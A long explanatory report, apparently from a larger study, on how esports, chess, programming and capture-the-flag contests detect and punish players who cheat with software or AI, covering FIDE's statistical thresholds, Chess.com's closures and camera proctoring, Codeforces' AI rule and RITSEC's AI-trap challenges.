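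Tournament organisers achieve much the same result through older, broader rules. BLAST prohibits "any form of overlay that provides information on top of the game client", except harmless displays such as the frame rate. The Esports World Cup bans information from outside the match and any "software that could be considered cheats", and its officials decide what that means. A clause this loose will cover new AI tools without an amendment, but players will find it hard to tell from it beforehand whether a particular tool is allowed.

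Human coaches face similar limits. At ESL's 2026 tournament in Cologne, they could communicate with players only during tactical timeouts and at half-time, and the ban on other communication covered shouting and touching, according to Dust2.in's *kakafu reveals details on X*. One coach said he faced exclusion from the tournament if he broke the rule again. It would be strange to let software give advice that a team's own coach may not give. Players have much more freedom when they prepare. BLAST lets them take paper notes to their desks, and its match rules do not restrict the use of AI to write them.

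ESIC does not appear to have a separate rule on AI coaching. Its general codes apply at BLAST events and the Esports World Cup, and in June 2026 MOONTON Games (2026), the publisher of Mobile Legends: Bang Bang, made ESIC's integrity provisions a licence condition for outside organisers of official tournaments. The International Esports Federation's *World Esports AI Ethics Guidelines Research Report Released* (2026) announces 27 guidelines, ten general and the others specific to training or competition. The guidelines may influence later rulebooks, but they do not by themselves give referees the power to disqualify anyone.

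### How many people cheat, and how they appeal

Cheaters appear in about 0.7 percent of ranked PC matches across League of Legends and VALORANT, according to a recent figure from Riot (Koskinas). Someone who plays 500 ranked matches in a year would meet a cheater in three or four of them. If each affected match has one cheater among its ten players, cheaters fill about one player slot in 1,400. The true rate must be somewhat higher, because Riot can count only the cheaters it detects.

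Riot's earlier figures suggest that cheating has become less common. When Riot brought Vanguard to League of Legends in 2024, it said that one game in 15 worldwide had recently contained a bot or a player using a script, according to PC Gamer's *We have not confirmed any instance of Vanguard bricking anyone's hardware*. That is nearly ten times the present rate, but the two figures cover different sets of games, and the older one includes bots. Riot Games' *Vanguard x LoL Retrospective* lists fewer ranked games with scripts among Vanguard's early benefits. Some decline therefore seems likely, though all the evidence comes from Riot, which made the software.

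Koskinas does not report how many players appeal their bans or how many bans Riot reverses. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot tell how often Vanguard punishes honest people. Esports Legal News' *The Art of the Cheat* (2025) describes publishers' appeals as internal, discretionary and often slow. BLAST allows appeals, except against penalties of three points or fewer. Its non-binding penalty guide suggests at least three points for bringing banned technology into the playing booth, so a player who gets the minimum cannot appeal.

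Penalties have also grown. The Esports World Cup normally bans cheaters for five years and takes back their prize money. In mid-2026 ESL (2026) extended the time it honours bans by Valve's anti-cheat system from two years to five, counted from the date of the ban. A player whom Valve bans at 16, in a match at home, may now have to wait until 21 to enter an ESL tournament. The longer period also increases the harm done by any mistaken ban.

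ESIC and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) have set up an outside tribunal for disputes in games and esports, WIPO announced. Such arbitration generally needs the consent of both sides, so it will help a banned player only if the publisher agrees to take part. Sport Integrity Australia's *Background information brief to CEO* points out that a player under an ESIC sanction can still compete in events run by organisers that are not ESIC members.

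### What players give up

Players have objected to Vanguard mostly because of the access it requires. A kernel driver has more control over a computer than almost any other program, and for years this one ran from the moment the machine started, whether or not its owner meant to play. A fault or security hole in such a driver could do serious damage. When Riot added Vanguard to League of Legends, some players complained that it had harmed their computers. Riot replied that it had confirmed no cases of broken hardware, but accepted that some people had problems. One player said the new requirements left a choice between an older version of Windows and a new PC.

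Riot argues that software with less access would not work, because a cheat in the kernel can feed false information to any program outside it. But since June 2026, Riot has let players whose computers have all the required security features switched on run Vanguard only while they play. Vanguard then relies on the security chip's record, which contains only each driver's name and digital fingerprint. About 35 percent of players qualified immediately, and only about 3 percent have computers that cannot support the features.

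That is a reasonable trade-off for someone with a recent machine. Tom's Hardware's *Riot Vanguard adds an on-demand mode* notes that two of the features slightly reduce the frame rate, which competitive players dislike. The scheme is optional for most people, but Riot already imposes some of the requirements on accounts or machines that it finds suspicious. Mohamed said that Riot was considering making one of them mandatory for everyone in the top ranks. He explained that Riot may restrict players it does not suspect of cheating, because their computers' configurations resemble those that cheats use. These players still cannot start VALORANT until they fix the problem.

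### Qualifying from home

Professionals on stage at a BLAST event play on BLAST's computers while referees watch. In online matches they play on home computers, and anti-cheat software, a camera and a recording replace the referees. BLAST lets coaches speak only during timeouts and at half-time on stage, but online they may speak at any time except during technical pauses, probably because nobody could enforce silence in eight or ten homes. An online result therefore shows how well five players do with continuous human advice.

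Teams qualify for many live matches by playing online, so a cheating team can take an honest team's place, as a cheating pupil can in USACO's online rounds. The cheating team also gets paid, even if it loses badly on stage. A team that finishes between 13th and 16th at a BLAST Open receives $20,000 in prize money and participation fees.

Organisers have responded by making online play more like a supervised exam taken at home. ESL now admits players to its online qualifiers only if they have verified status on FACEIT, the platform run by the same company. This is practical for a few hundred professionals who have contracts and reputations to lose. Nobody could watch two camera feeds for every ranked online match, so ordinary players have to rely almost entirely on software to catch cheats. The result of a live final remains the most trustworthy. A team that plays much worse there than it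 did online will attract attention, although nerves and travel can also make a team play worse.

### Help from outside the machine

Inspecting a player's computer works less well against cheats that run outside it. Riot uses the term pixelbots for cheats that use computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, to find a target on the screen and then aim or fire for the player. Some run on the player's computer, and others use separate hardware. Koskinas names pixelbots as the next priority once better hardware security has freed some of Riot's staff. Image recognition and cheap devices are both improving, so pixelbots will probably be the hardest cheats to stop by controlling equipment.

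Koskinas replies that the aim is to make cheating more expensive, not to prevent all of it. Some cheating hardware now costs about $6,000. Few people will pay that much to climb an amateur ranking, but it is a small sum compared with the $150,000 first prize at a BLAST Open.

At live events, organisers can search players as well as their machines, much as chess officials scan players for hidden devices. Esports World Cup organisers may inspect participants and their equipment without notice, and participants may not refuse. The rules ban electronics including smart rings and vaporisers, as well as signals from the audience.

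Online, Riot has to go back to judging the player. Its staff examine a suspect's style of play, past performance and reports from opponents, according to Riot Games. VALORANT's servers also check performance data alone for cheating, but this mostly catches people whose cheating is too blatant to be mistaken for skill. Someone who takes only a little help is much harder to distinguish from an honest player who has improved.

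## Inferring assistance from the moves: chess

Chess officials rely much more than esports officials on how well someone played. They hold that a person can play so far above their usual level that the moves alone prove cheating, even if nobody finds a phone. This argument is stronger in chess than almost anywhere else. Every regular tournament player has a rating, calculated from past results, that predicts how well they will do. An engine can evaluate every possible move, so officials don't have to depend on an expert's impression of what looks inhuman. Hundreds of thousands of recorded games also show which moves players of each strength normally choose.

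The method can also catch people whom a search would miss. A player may have an accomplice in the audience or discard a receiver before being scanned, but the moves stay on record. In online games, the moves may be the only evidence. Official correspondence chess permits engines, so it doesn't need the method. A careful test can also help clear an honest player whose surprising wins have started rumours.

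### From screening to the full test

FIDE, the International Chess Federation, uses a method developed by Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo. In *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*, Regan compares finding an engine's top-ranked move to getting heads in a coin toss. A player rated about 2100, a strong amateur, chooses the same move as the engine Stockfish about 50% of the time. The rate is 39% for a player rated 1400 and 61% for one rated 2800, the level of the very best players.

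Luck also affects chess players' results, which scatter around their expected level in much the same bell-shaped pattern as coin tosses. Someone who tosses a fair coin 100 times will usually get within about five heads of 50. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely results spread, is five heads in this case.

Regan's first stage, screening, puts every player on this coin-tossing scale. A score of 50 means that someone played exactly as their rating predicts, and each five points above that is one standard deviation. The software uses the same engine settings for everyone and by default counts all moves from the ninth to the sixtieth. This consistency matters when a rival complains after checking a game at home. An engine's preferred move changes as it calculates, so a suspicious rival can count a match if the played move appears at any point. They can also pick out the stretch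 of the game that looks worst.

Screening can cover a whole tournament within an hour of the last game, but it only shows officials where to look. About one honest performance in 750 scores 65 or more, so a very large event should produce one or two. About one in 30,000 reaches 70, and FIDE's prize-giving events generate nearly 100,000 individual performances a year. In 2023 Regan found a score of 75 by a player rated in the 1400s who had won only four points out of nine. On a perfect bell curve, a score that high should occur about once in 3.5 million performances. Regan offers it as an example of a natural outlier, but it also suggests that extreme raw scores occur more often than a bell curve predicts.

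The second stage, the full test, takes hours for each game. It estimates how likely a player of a given strength is to choose each possible move in the positions that arose. *Computer move?*, an article by the economics consultancy Oxera, explains that the model describes a player with two numbers, one for how well they distinguish between moves of nearly equal value and one for how reliably they avoid bad moves. If one move is far better than the rest, the model gives most players a high probability of finding it, so finding it is weak evidence of help. Repeatedly picking the engine's choice from several plausible moves is much stronger evidence.

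The full test then compares the player's moves with these expectations in three ways. It counts how often the player made the engine's first choice, and how often they played a move that the engine rated equal to the best. It also measures the average value their moves lost, on an adjusted scale. The test combines the three results into one z-score, the number of standard deviations between the player's performance and the model's prediction.

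The full test usually makes a suspicious result look less suspicious. A player who scored above 65 in screening may have faced many positions with only one sensible move, and their z-score then falls into the normal range. Regan insists that only the full test can support a judgment, and has resisted making it available at the push of a button because that would encourage officials to rush.

### When FIDE presumes guilt

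Under its *Fair Play Regulations* (2024), which took effect on 18 November 2024, FIDE presumes that a player cheated if their z-score is above 5.00 in a game at the board or 4.25 online. If its Fair Play Commission then brings a case, the player has to prove their innocence. These thresholds apply when there is no other evidence, but a score of 2.50 or more can support other evidence. FIDE has approved only Regan's method so far, though it could approve others.

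Oxera gives 4.5 as the threshold in use before these rules. FIDE has therefore made it harder to convict someone on statistics alone at the board and easier online, where it believes cheating is much more common. It chose the figures to satisfy the Court of Arbitration for Sport, whose standard of proof is "comfortable satisfaction". FIDE takes this to mean between 99 and 99.9 percent confidence in a chess case.

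The regulations do not list what evidence would rebut the presumption. A teenager might show that their rating had lagged behind a year of rapid improvement, or a player might produce home analysis of the same positions. Without such evidence, it is very difficult for players to prove that they had no help, which is the main objection to shifting the burden of proof. FIDE's defence must be that hardly any honest player will ever face that burden.

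FIDE treats a complaint as manifestly unfounded if it rests only on an unsupported assumption that a person is playing above their rating. Its investigators must also consider physical evidence and witness accounts. A majority of the commission must vote to send a case to the separate body that imposes penalties.

The thresholds appear to be unchanged. The Council decisions that FIDE (2025) published in December include updates to the Fair Play Commission's definitions, financial rules and titles, but not to the regulations on cheating. In April the Council only noted the commission's report and approved titles, according to FIDE (2026). A later list from FIDE (2026) shows that in August the Council approved more titles and sent a draft of the Laws of Chess back for discussion. ChessBase's *Main decisions of the FIDE General Assembly 2026* (2026) mentions no change either.

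### The odds that a flagged player cheated

If the bell curve holds, an honest performance will exceed a z-score of 5.00 about once in 3.5 million times and 4.25 about once in 94,000. The odds that a player who scores above 5.00 cheated also depend on how common cheating is, so they are not simply 3.5 million to one. Regan illustrates this with a medical example. Suppose a test is 99.9 percent accurate and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among 10,000 people, the one who is ill will test positive, but so will about ten who are well, so someone who tests positive is probably healthy.

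The odds that a flagged chess player cheated depend on the base rate, which is the share of players who cheat, estimated before looking at the particular case. Regan puts it at about one in 10,000 at the board and about one in 50 online. Of 35 million performances at the board, about 3,500 would involve cheating, and about ten honest ones would exceed a score of 5.00 by chance. If every cheat also exceeded 5.00, the odds that a flagged player had cheated would be 350 to 1. Of five million performances online, 100,000 would involve cheating, and about 52 honest ones would exceed 4.25 by chance. If every cheat also exceeded 4.25, the odds would be about 1,900 to 1.

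Many cheats will not exceed the threshold, however, because they take too little help. The odds fall in proportion.

| Share of cheats who exceed the threshold | At the board (5.00) | Online (4.25) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 350 to 1 | 1,900 to 1 |
| Half | 175 to 1 | 950 to 1 |
| One in ten | 35 to 1 | 190 to 1 |
| One in a hundred | 3.5 to 1 | 19 to 1 |

Nobody knows which row is right. FIDE estimates the odds that an online player above the threshold cheated at about 1,000 to 1, which fits a base rate of one in 50 if about half of cheats exceed the threshold. Its estimate for games at the board is less secure, despite the higher threshold, because cheating there is so rare. Those odds drop below 99 to 1, the bottom of FIDE's range, if fewer than about three in ten cheats exceed 5.00. The online odds drop that low only if fewer than about one in 20 cheats exceed 4.25.

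The risk to honest players as a group is small. Among 100,000 honest performances, about a year's worth from FIDE's prize-giving events, the expected number scoring above 5.00 is 0.03, so FIDE would wrongly presume guilt about once in 35 years. The expected number is one above 4.25 and about 620 above 2.50.

A score of 2.50 therefore does not prove cheating by itself. With a base rate of one cheat in 10,000, about ten performances by cheats would accompany those 100,000, so at least 60 honest players would exceed 2.50 for each cheat who did. The case has to rest mainly on evidence that is independent of the moves, such as a phone in the toilets. A grandmaster's opinion that the moves looked inhuman is mostly not independent, and counting it alongside the z-score would count the same good moves twice.

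These figures all assume that the bell curve holds far out in its tail and that the player's rating is right. Oxera describes a 2015 study by Barnes and Hernandez-Castro of 120,000 games played before 2005, when hardly anyone could have cheated with an engine. Regan's method would have flagged at least 92 of the players as suspicious. If all 92 had scored above 4.5, something would be badly wrong, because chance would produce about one such score in that many games. But Oxera does not give the cut-off, and a low one would flag far more than 92 players by chance.

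Outdated ratings are probably the greater danger. The z-score measures how far someone outplayed their rating, and FIDE infers from it that they had help. During the pandemic, many young players trained for months without official games, so their ratings were too low when tournaments resumed. In separate work on online games, Regan adjusts for the expected improvement of players born since 2000, but a prodigy who improves faster than is typical could still be wrongly suspected.

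### A few moves of help

The coin-tossing scale also shows why the test misses people who cheat sparingly. A player who normally matches the engine on half of their moves and gets help with three moves in 100 would have found one or two of those three anyway. Their expected number of matches therefore rises only from 50 to 51.5, less than a third of a standard deviation. To score five standard deviations above the expected number, they would need 75 matches, and so would need help with about half of their moves.

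Combining many games makes frequent cheating easier to detect. A player who gets help with one move in five would be two standard deviations above expectation after 100 moves, but more than six after 1,000. A player who gets help with three moves in 100 would need nearly 28,000 moves, or several hundred games, to reach five standard deviations. Regan's full test uses more information from each move than this simple count does, but it has the same difficulty detecting rare help.

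Cheats can also disguise what they do. Oxera suggests they might play an engine's second or third choice. This helps less than it seems to, because the full test also measures how little value a player's moves lose. They do better to consult the engine only once or twice, when the position is hardest. In a game between top grandmasters, that may be all the help a player needs, since they can find the other moves themselves.

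In September 2022 Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, lost to the teenage grandmaster Hans Niemann and withdrew from the tournament. Niemann soon admitted having cheated online at 12 and again at 16, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Cheating Scandal Rocking the Chess World*. Carlsen alleged that Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than he had admitted. Niemann then sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for $100 million. Regan analysed their game and did not find that Niemann was likely to have cheated.

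This is what one would expect if Niemann played honestly, but one would expect the same from any grandmaster who had received one or two hints, so it could not satisfy people who suspected him of that. The test can check a claim that someone played like an engine throughout, but it cannot show whether a top player took help once.

Researchers have instead tried to recognise cheating from the style of play. Oxera describes a 2021 study that trained neural networks on 5,000 games played by cheats and honest players on Lichess, another chess site. The networks classified only 52 to 57 percent of new games correctly, barely better than guessing. The sample was small, and the researchers had to assume that banned players had cheated in the games selected. Better data might improve the results, but it is hard to collect because few cheats will say which moves were their own.

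### Searching players at the board

Statistical detection is weakest at the events with the highest stakes, so FIDE also tries to keep devices out of the playing hall. Its *Fair Play Protection Measures*, approved with the regulations on cheating, divide tournaments into three levels. World events, major continental championships and tournaments with more than €100,000 in prizes need maximum protection. National championships, tournaments where players can qualify for the main titles and those with at least €15,000 in prizes need the middle level. Other rated events, including national junior championships, need only standard protection.

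At the top level, organisers must provide secure storage for phones, keep players apart from spectators and check some players at random or after their games. The equipment may include metal detectors, cameras, thermal cameras, Bluetooth scanners and non-linear scanners, which can detect electronics even when switched off. FIDE wants one fair-play specialist for every 50 players at some of these events and one for every 100 at the rest. A standard event must use at least one kind of device, and the same person can be both arbiter and fair-play official.

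FIDE has so far made the measures compulsory only for its world events and events it helps to fund. It encourages other organisers to adopt them, but those running small weekend tournaments are unlikely to buy a thermal camera. Ordinary events therefore have less protection, although a junior's rating or first title may depend on the results.

When a search finds a device, officials hardly need statistical evidence. After the fifth round of a 2025 festival in Ljubljana, arbiters found a phone in a young player's shoe, showing the position from the player's game. FIDE's investigators obtained an analysis from Regan but did not base their conclusions on it. FIDE's *Case no.2/2026* (2026) records a two-year worldwide ban and describes further study of the analysis as irrelevant, since officials had caught the player "red-handed". The panel treated the player's age and clean record as reasons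 for leniency. It also cited earlier cases, including two in which grandmasters lost their titles and received three-year bans for using phones during play.

### Closing accounts by the hundred thousand

Nobody can physically search the players on Chess.com, a website with 250 million registered users. People played more than 23 million games there on 17 February 2026, according to *State of Chess*, the site's summary of a company broadcast. About 30 people work on its fair-play team. If each of them checked one game a minute without stopping, the team would need nearly a year and a half to check that day's games.

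Software therefore makes most of the decisions. Chess.com's *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com* says the site examines more than 100 factors in how people play and automatically closes an account when the combination is extremely improbable. According to Korley's *Titled Review Process Explained* (2025), about 90 percent of closures happen this way. Players with titles such as grandmaster are harder to judge because they can play very well without help. A committee of eight analysts handles their cases and closes an account only by unanimous vote.

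Monthly closures for cheating ranged from about 105,000 in October 2025 (*Fair Play Update*, October 2025) to 163,856 in May 2026 (*Ratings, Prizes, And More This Month At Chess.com*, 2026). There were 148,623 in June 2026, including 18 titled players (*Bears, Bullet, Brilliant*, 2026), about a quarter more than the 119,000 in June 2025 (*Fair Play Update*, July 2025).

The increase does not necessarily mean that more people cheat, because Chess.com has grown and has repeatedly improved its detection. The January *Fair Play Update* (2026) gives a better measure: Chess.com closed the accounts of 0.48 percent of active users in December and 0.52 percent in January. This is still not a cheating rate, because it leaves out cheaters whom Chess.com missed and may count someone twice if they return with a new account. Korley's *Breaking Down 100,000 Closures a Month* (2025) reports that nearly 40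 percent of closed accounts were no more than two weeks old.

Korley gives a median of 52 games before an account is closed, down from 63 in December 2024. Some of those games may have been honest, but a typical cheat still has time to beat dozens of people. Chess.com partly compensates opponents by returning rating points, more than 46 million in June 2026.

Chess.com does not publish its thresholds, because cheats would use them. It had a Harvard statistician review its system in 2016, and the American chess federation endorsed the system in 2020. It has also shown the system to leading grandmasters who signed confidentiality agreements. This is some reassurance, but outsiders cannot check the error rate as they can check the arithmetic behind FIDE's rules. Chess.com's policy also lets it close an account if it merely suspects a violation. It granted 0.2 percent of the appeals it reviewed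 in early 2025.

The number of mistakes depends heavily on how many players are tested. The January figures imply about 29 million active users. If Chess.com tested each of them once a month and used FIDE's online threshold of 4.25, about 300 honest players would exceed it every month. They would account for only one in 500 closures, and most of them would lose a hobby account rather than a title. But 300 mistakes a month is far more than FIDE's one in 35 years, and the software may test people far more often than once a month. Chess.com accepts that it makes some mistakes, and argues that a threshold high enough to prevent nearly all of them would let tens of thousands of cheats go on playing.

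### How many cheat in Titled Tuesday

Titled Tuesday, Chess.com's weekly online tournament for titled players, offers prize money, and some grandmasters have alleged that cheating there is common. Chess.com's fair-play team tried to measure how common it is in *Estimating Cheating Rates in Titled Tuesday* (2024). The team built a model that predicts how likely each player is to win, draw or lose a game from the two players' ratings and a few other facts, then used it to simulate every game of each tournament 10,000 times. This gave each player a range covering at least 95 percent of their simulated scores. The team counted players as overperforming if their actual score was above their range.

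Some honest players will overperform in any large tournament, and the same simulations show how many to expect. The team subtracted that number from the number who did overperform to estimate how many had cheated. In one tournament in July 2023, eight of the 438 players overperformed and the model expected five, so the estimate was three cheaters, or 0.68 percent. The estimate does not identify which three. Chance alone produced eight or more overperformers in 17 percent of the simulations, so a single tournament shows very little. From November 2020 to March 2024, the estimate was below 2 percent in 99 percent of the tournaments and zero or less in a little over a third.

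The method counts only cheating that produces an exceptional score. If only one cheater in three overperformed, the true rate would be about three times the estimate. The team partly addressed this by combining 10 or 20 consecutive tournaments, so that small gains would add up. The estimates tended to rise, as they would if some people cheated only occasionally, but the vast majority stayed below 2 percent.

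The scores miss many of the players whose accounts the team closes. In the year to March 2024, Chess.com closed the accounts of 1.1 percent of participants for cheating in the tournament. The rate was 3.6 percent among players who had overperformed at least once and 0.7 percent among those who never had. But the second group was much larger, so each group accounted for about half of the closures. Since the players in the second group had no exceptional results, Chess.com must have caught them by their moves or behaviour.

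Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik was among those who alleged widespread cheating. FIDE suspended him in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Chess federation suspends former world champion who accused Naroditsky of cheating* (2026). Regan checked the claim independently in *Evidence against widespread cheating in Titled Tuesday competitions* (2024), using FIDE ratings, which cheating on Chess.com cannot inflate. He looked at the lower-rated player in each game, since many cheats would appear among underdogs who played too well. These players' average screening scores were no higher than the expected 50.

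That is good evidence against mass cheating. If one underdog in ten had played two standard deviations too well, the average should have risen by a full point. It is weaker evidence against a rate of 1 or 2 percent, which would raise the average by only 0.1 or 0.2. Regan acknowledges that the figures may be slightly skewed, and that scores tend to be a little low for players who lose, as underdogs usually do. Together, the two studies make a rate of a few percent or less much more plausible than the worst allegations, though even 1 percent would mean four cheats in a tournament of 400.

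### Cameras for everyone who plays for money

Chess.com no longer relies mainly on inference for prize events. It used to supervise some players by Zoom, often choosing those who had been doing unusually well. Zoom could not give each of several hundred players a private room, and staff had to ask players to show which programs were running. Since September 2025, everyone in Titled Tuesday has had to use Proctor, the company's monitoring software, which lets staff see the player through two cameras, hear the room, watch the screen and list the programs on the computer.

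Korley's *Proctor Eliminates Most Cheating in Prize Events* (2025) reports that closures of titled players' accounts for cheating in prize events fell by half. Seven of the remaining cases came from events that did not use Proctor. Since the change, Chess.com had closed six accounts for violations it saw through the software, typically impersonation or taking advice from someone nearby. The video settled all six cases without any argument about probabilities. Korley knew of only one case of engine use on Proctor since June, and it happened before the software was compulsory for everyone.

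The numbers are small, the comparison covers only a few months, and Chess.com made the product. More than 500 titled players had already been under Zoom or Proctor supervision early in 2025, so the earlier period also included some camera monitoring. Korley's main evidence that engine use has nearly vanished is the near disappearance of unexplained overperformance. That measure would miss someone who hid a small device from both cameras and used it twice in a tournament. Still, a large fall in blatant cheating is easy to believe, since it is now much harder to do.

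Some cheating may have moved from prize events to ordinary games. Rozovsky (2025) reported in *Fair Play Update* that Chess.com closed the accounts of 24 titled players in September 2025, mostly for cheating in ordinary games. Another *Fair Play Update* (2025) reported 16 closures in November, all but a couple of them for ordinary games. Korley attributes these closures to staff having more time to review ordinary games now that prize events need less investigation. Both explanations may be true, and the totals are not enough to distinguish between them.

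The cameras inconvenience honest players and sometimes lead to lost points. Players need a computer and a second camera, and some have complained of lag. During the Chess.com Open in early 2026, the grandmasters Fabiano Caruana and Raunak Sadhwani publicly objected to receiving no points for a round. Chess.com attributed such cases to disconnections or players leaving the tournament, and said many problems people blamed on Proctor came from their own connections or devices. It still changed the rule so that a titled player who disconnects during a prize event is paired again in the next round.

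## Banning AI and auditing entrants: programming and security contests

Chess.com can put cameras on everyone in Titled Tuesday because the event has only a few hundred players, and they want the prize money. Most online programming and security contests are free and open to anyone with a browser. Small staffs or student volunteers run them, sometimes for many thousands of entrants whom they cannot watch. Most of these organisers forbid AI, trust entrants to comply and check the top-ranked ones.

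There is a good case for banning AI and auditing the leading entrants. A clear ban tells honest contestants what is allowed and removes a cheat's easiest excuse. Spectators and employers look mainly at the leading places, so checking those entrants protects much of the ranking's usefulness. Most contestants also seem to want the ban. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *FAIR*, surveyed 207 competitive programmers and found that 89 percent considered using AI in an official contest essentially cheating. Nearly as many said they would follow whatever rules the organisers set, but only 61 percent trusted organisers to enforce them fairly.

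People who answer a survey about fairness probably care about it more than most, and cheaters have a reason to lie. One contestant who had denounced AI cheating to the researchers later appeared in a volunteer-run database of cheaters. The contestant admitted borrowing ideas from classmates in a computer lab, denied using AI, and opened a new account.

### The Codeforces rule

Codeforces runs rounds of about two hours in which contestants write programs to solve around five problems. Its software tests each program immediately and updates a public ranking. In September 2024, soon after OpenAI released o1, its founder, Mike Mirzayanov, announced that neural networks had reached heights "that cannot be overlooked" and restricted their use in live rounds. The Decoder reported that o1 had almost reached the site's "Master" level in a live contest.

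Contestants may not give an AI system all or part of a problem, or a summary of it, to get code or a description of the solution, nor may they ask AI why the judge rejected their program. They may use it to translate the problem, as long as it does not interpret or summarise the text, and to complete syntax or write routine code such as input and output functions. The general test is whether AI substitutes for the contestant's own reasoning. Such rules need frequent review, and *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) describes changes planned by the Japanese site AtCoder.

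To catch offenders, Mirzayanov relied on a method from before the AI era. If two contestants submit matching code that was not on the internet before the round, Codeforces treats the match as evidence of cheating. This can catch AI use when two people ask the same chatbot the same question and get the same program. A reader asked what would happen if the AI wrote a different program for each of them. Mirzayanov replied that Codeforces also could not tell whether someone had a large team of friends supplying ideas, and that in online contests "we cannot enforce all the rules strictly". The site had always done what it could, and he hoped that a significant number of participants would keep following the rules.

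### What the checks catch

*The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (2025), a review of earlier research, found that simple changes to a program, or new code from an AI, can evade the widely used similarity checkers. A contest coordinator told Pan and colleagues about users who had relied on AI in thirty contests without triggering one automatic warning.

The same researchers analysed 336 rated Codeforces rounds held between 2022 and 2025, with 4.8 million entries. Codeforces removed 2 to 3 percent of entrants in the two lowest divisions, compared with about 1.8 percent in the second division and 0.18 percent in the first, where the strongest contestants compete. The rates did not jump after the ban, and in two divisions they fell slightly. Cheating is unlikely to have stayed level, because models improved so much over those years. Some people who would once have copied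 from each other, which the checker detects, probably began to copy from AI instead.

Pan and colleagues also looked for indirect signs of cheating. After the ban, a larger share of correct programs was in Python, and more contestants submitted solutions at almost perfectly regular intervals. They accept that neither trend proves cheating, and the second is especially weak evidence. Someone who solves three problems has only two gaps between submissions, which will sometimes be nearly equal by chance.

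A commenter on a post by Um_nik, who coordinates Codeforces rounds, explained why it is difficult for Codeforces to copy the chess method of looking for people who perform too far above their rating. A programming round yields only a few short texts, compared with the dozens of moves in a chess game. Suppose a contestant has an even chance of solving the hardest problem within their reach, gets the idea from a chatbot on a phone and then writes the program unaided. The code will be in their usual style, and the result will fit their rating. Even if they do this in every round, the evidence builds up very slowly.

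Cheating can also harm honest contestants before the cheats are removed. In Global Round 29, in autumn 2025, a number-theory problem worth 4,500 points attracted more correct solutions than the one before it, worth 3,000. The problem setters had tried their problems on several AI tools, but not on the most expensive version of ChatGPT, which could solve this one. Contestants can see how many people have solved each problem, and many took the high count as a sign that this one was easy and skipped others they might have solved. Codeforces later removed cheats and recalculated ratings, but this didn't make up for the time those contestants had lost.

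Um_nik, who coordinated that round, considers this the worst effect of the cheating and advises contestants to trust the counts less. A contestant, SirOcylder, complained about the round, and one of its organisers replied that removing cheats by hand "does not seem sustainable".

By March 2026 Codeforces staff were openly banning people without conclusive proof. Vladosiya, an administrator, explained that staff cannot see anyone's conversations with AI tools, so they sometimes have to act on several red flags together. In the case being discussed, a contestant had solved a hard problem in four and a half minutes, a time only a few of the world's best had matched. The contestant had also renamed variables and changed spacing between submissions for no obvious reason. Staff found second accounts and older cases of shared code as well. Those older violations are a reason to distrust the contestant's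 excuses but are not evidence of AI use. Vladosiya argued that if staff did not act on such signs, "we will get overwhelmed by a wave of cheaters".

Contestants also describe cheating as a serious problem. According to DNR, AI solved at least seven problems in one first-division round, and a cheat who used it quickly would have finished fourth or better. DNR concluded that ratings no longer had much value. In *Enough Is Enough*, vn4k (2026) complained that detection depended on the community and caught only a few cheats, and proposed an automatic system that would use code style and solving speed together.

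Changes in the rankings are better evidence than general impressions. When Codeforces removed cheats after the last round of 2025, ink65536 rose from 3,141st to 3,017th, which means that about 4 percent of the contestants ranked higher were removed. For a commenter who rose from 604th to 568th, the share was about 6 percent. chenhongrui reported that seven of the top ten in a second-division round at around the same time turned out to have used AI.

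These figures are consistent with the low removal rates that Pan and colleagues found. In a round with 10,000 entrants, 200 cheaters are only 2 percent of the field, but they are enough to fill the top 20 places ten times over. An honest contestant near the top may lose nearly all the benefit of ranking well, even though an ordinary contestant may drop only a few places.

Bans don't keep people away for long, because they can easily open new accounts. A steward at one platform told Pan and colleagues that staff could catch 200 AI cheats in an evening and see them return under new names a week later. Some Codeforces members want the site to verify phone numbers. According to a commenter on ink65536's post, Mirzayanov has refused because he likes "the idea of basic privacy".

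### RITSEC's strict ban

By early 2026, AI had also changed the results of capture-the-flag contests, in which teams solve security puzzles to obtain secret strings called flags. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) reports that sixteen teams solved every puzzle in that year's contest at BSidesSF, a San Francisco security conference, and that the top ten had automated the whole process. The writer had come fifth in 2025, playing alone, and estimated that the same unaided performance would now earn about 75th place. OtterSec's *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* (2026) asks why anyone would design a puzzle to teach something if entrants just hand it to a model.

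RITSEC, a student club at the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT), held its annual contest online from 3 to 5 April 2026, according to CTFtime (2026), a site that ranks teams worldwide. Another contest, KalmarCTF, had recently invited teams to declare that they used little AI and be ranked separately. RITSEC decided to ban AI outright and enforce the ban strictly. The organiser who ran the challenges published a detailed account on sylvie.fyi (2026).

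The written rule banned using AI "to autonomously solve challenges". The organisers meant that a team could ask a chatbot to explain a general technique but could not show it the challenge files or anything derived from them. But a team that gave an AI the files and directed each step might have believed that this was not autonomous use and was therefore allowed.

Several of the organiser's twelve challenges were designed to expose teams that used AI. They were not especially hard, but a competent person would need perhaps 20 to 30 minutes to work out what was going on, while a model would do so almost instantly. In one, each character of the flag depended on a tower of powers far too large to calculate. Players needed only its remainder after division by 256, which can be found with a known trick from number theory, but a good player would still have to understand the mathematics and think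 of the trick. In another, players had to discover that a web page's styling code was imitating a computer processor, extract the program it ran and take that program apart. Many teams seemed to finish within ten minutes.

RITSEC required teams to submit each flag as soon as they found it, so that a team could not explain a burst of quick answers by claiming it had solved the puzzles earlier and saved up the flags. It disqualified nobody for speed alone, but treated a fast time as a reason to look at the team's other answers and ask how the team had reached them.

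The strongest sign of AI use was a made-up flag. A model that can reproduce the format of a flag but cannot solve the puzzle often generates a plausible one from the puzzle's theme, and a careless team submits it. A person working through the puzzle would not arrive at such a string, so RITSEC disqualified these teams immediately and discussed the matter only if they appealed. Most of its disqualifications happened this way.

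### What a hundred disqualifications measure

RITSEC disqualified just over 100 of the about 800 teams that entered, or roughly one in eight, but it did not check every team, so this is not an estimate of how many cheated. During the contest, the organiser looked through the top 15 to 20 teams every few hours. After it ended, the check covered about the top 50, plus the ten best academic teams and the five best from RIT. The organiser is confident that checking further down would have led to many more disqualifications. The rate among the teams RITSEC examined must have been well above one in eight. If it examined 150 teams, for instance, it disqualified about two out of three.

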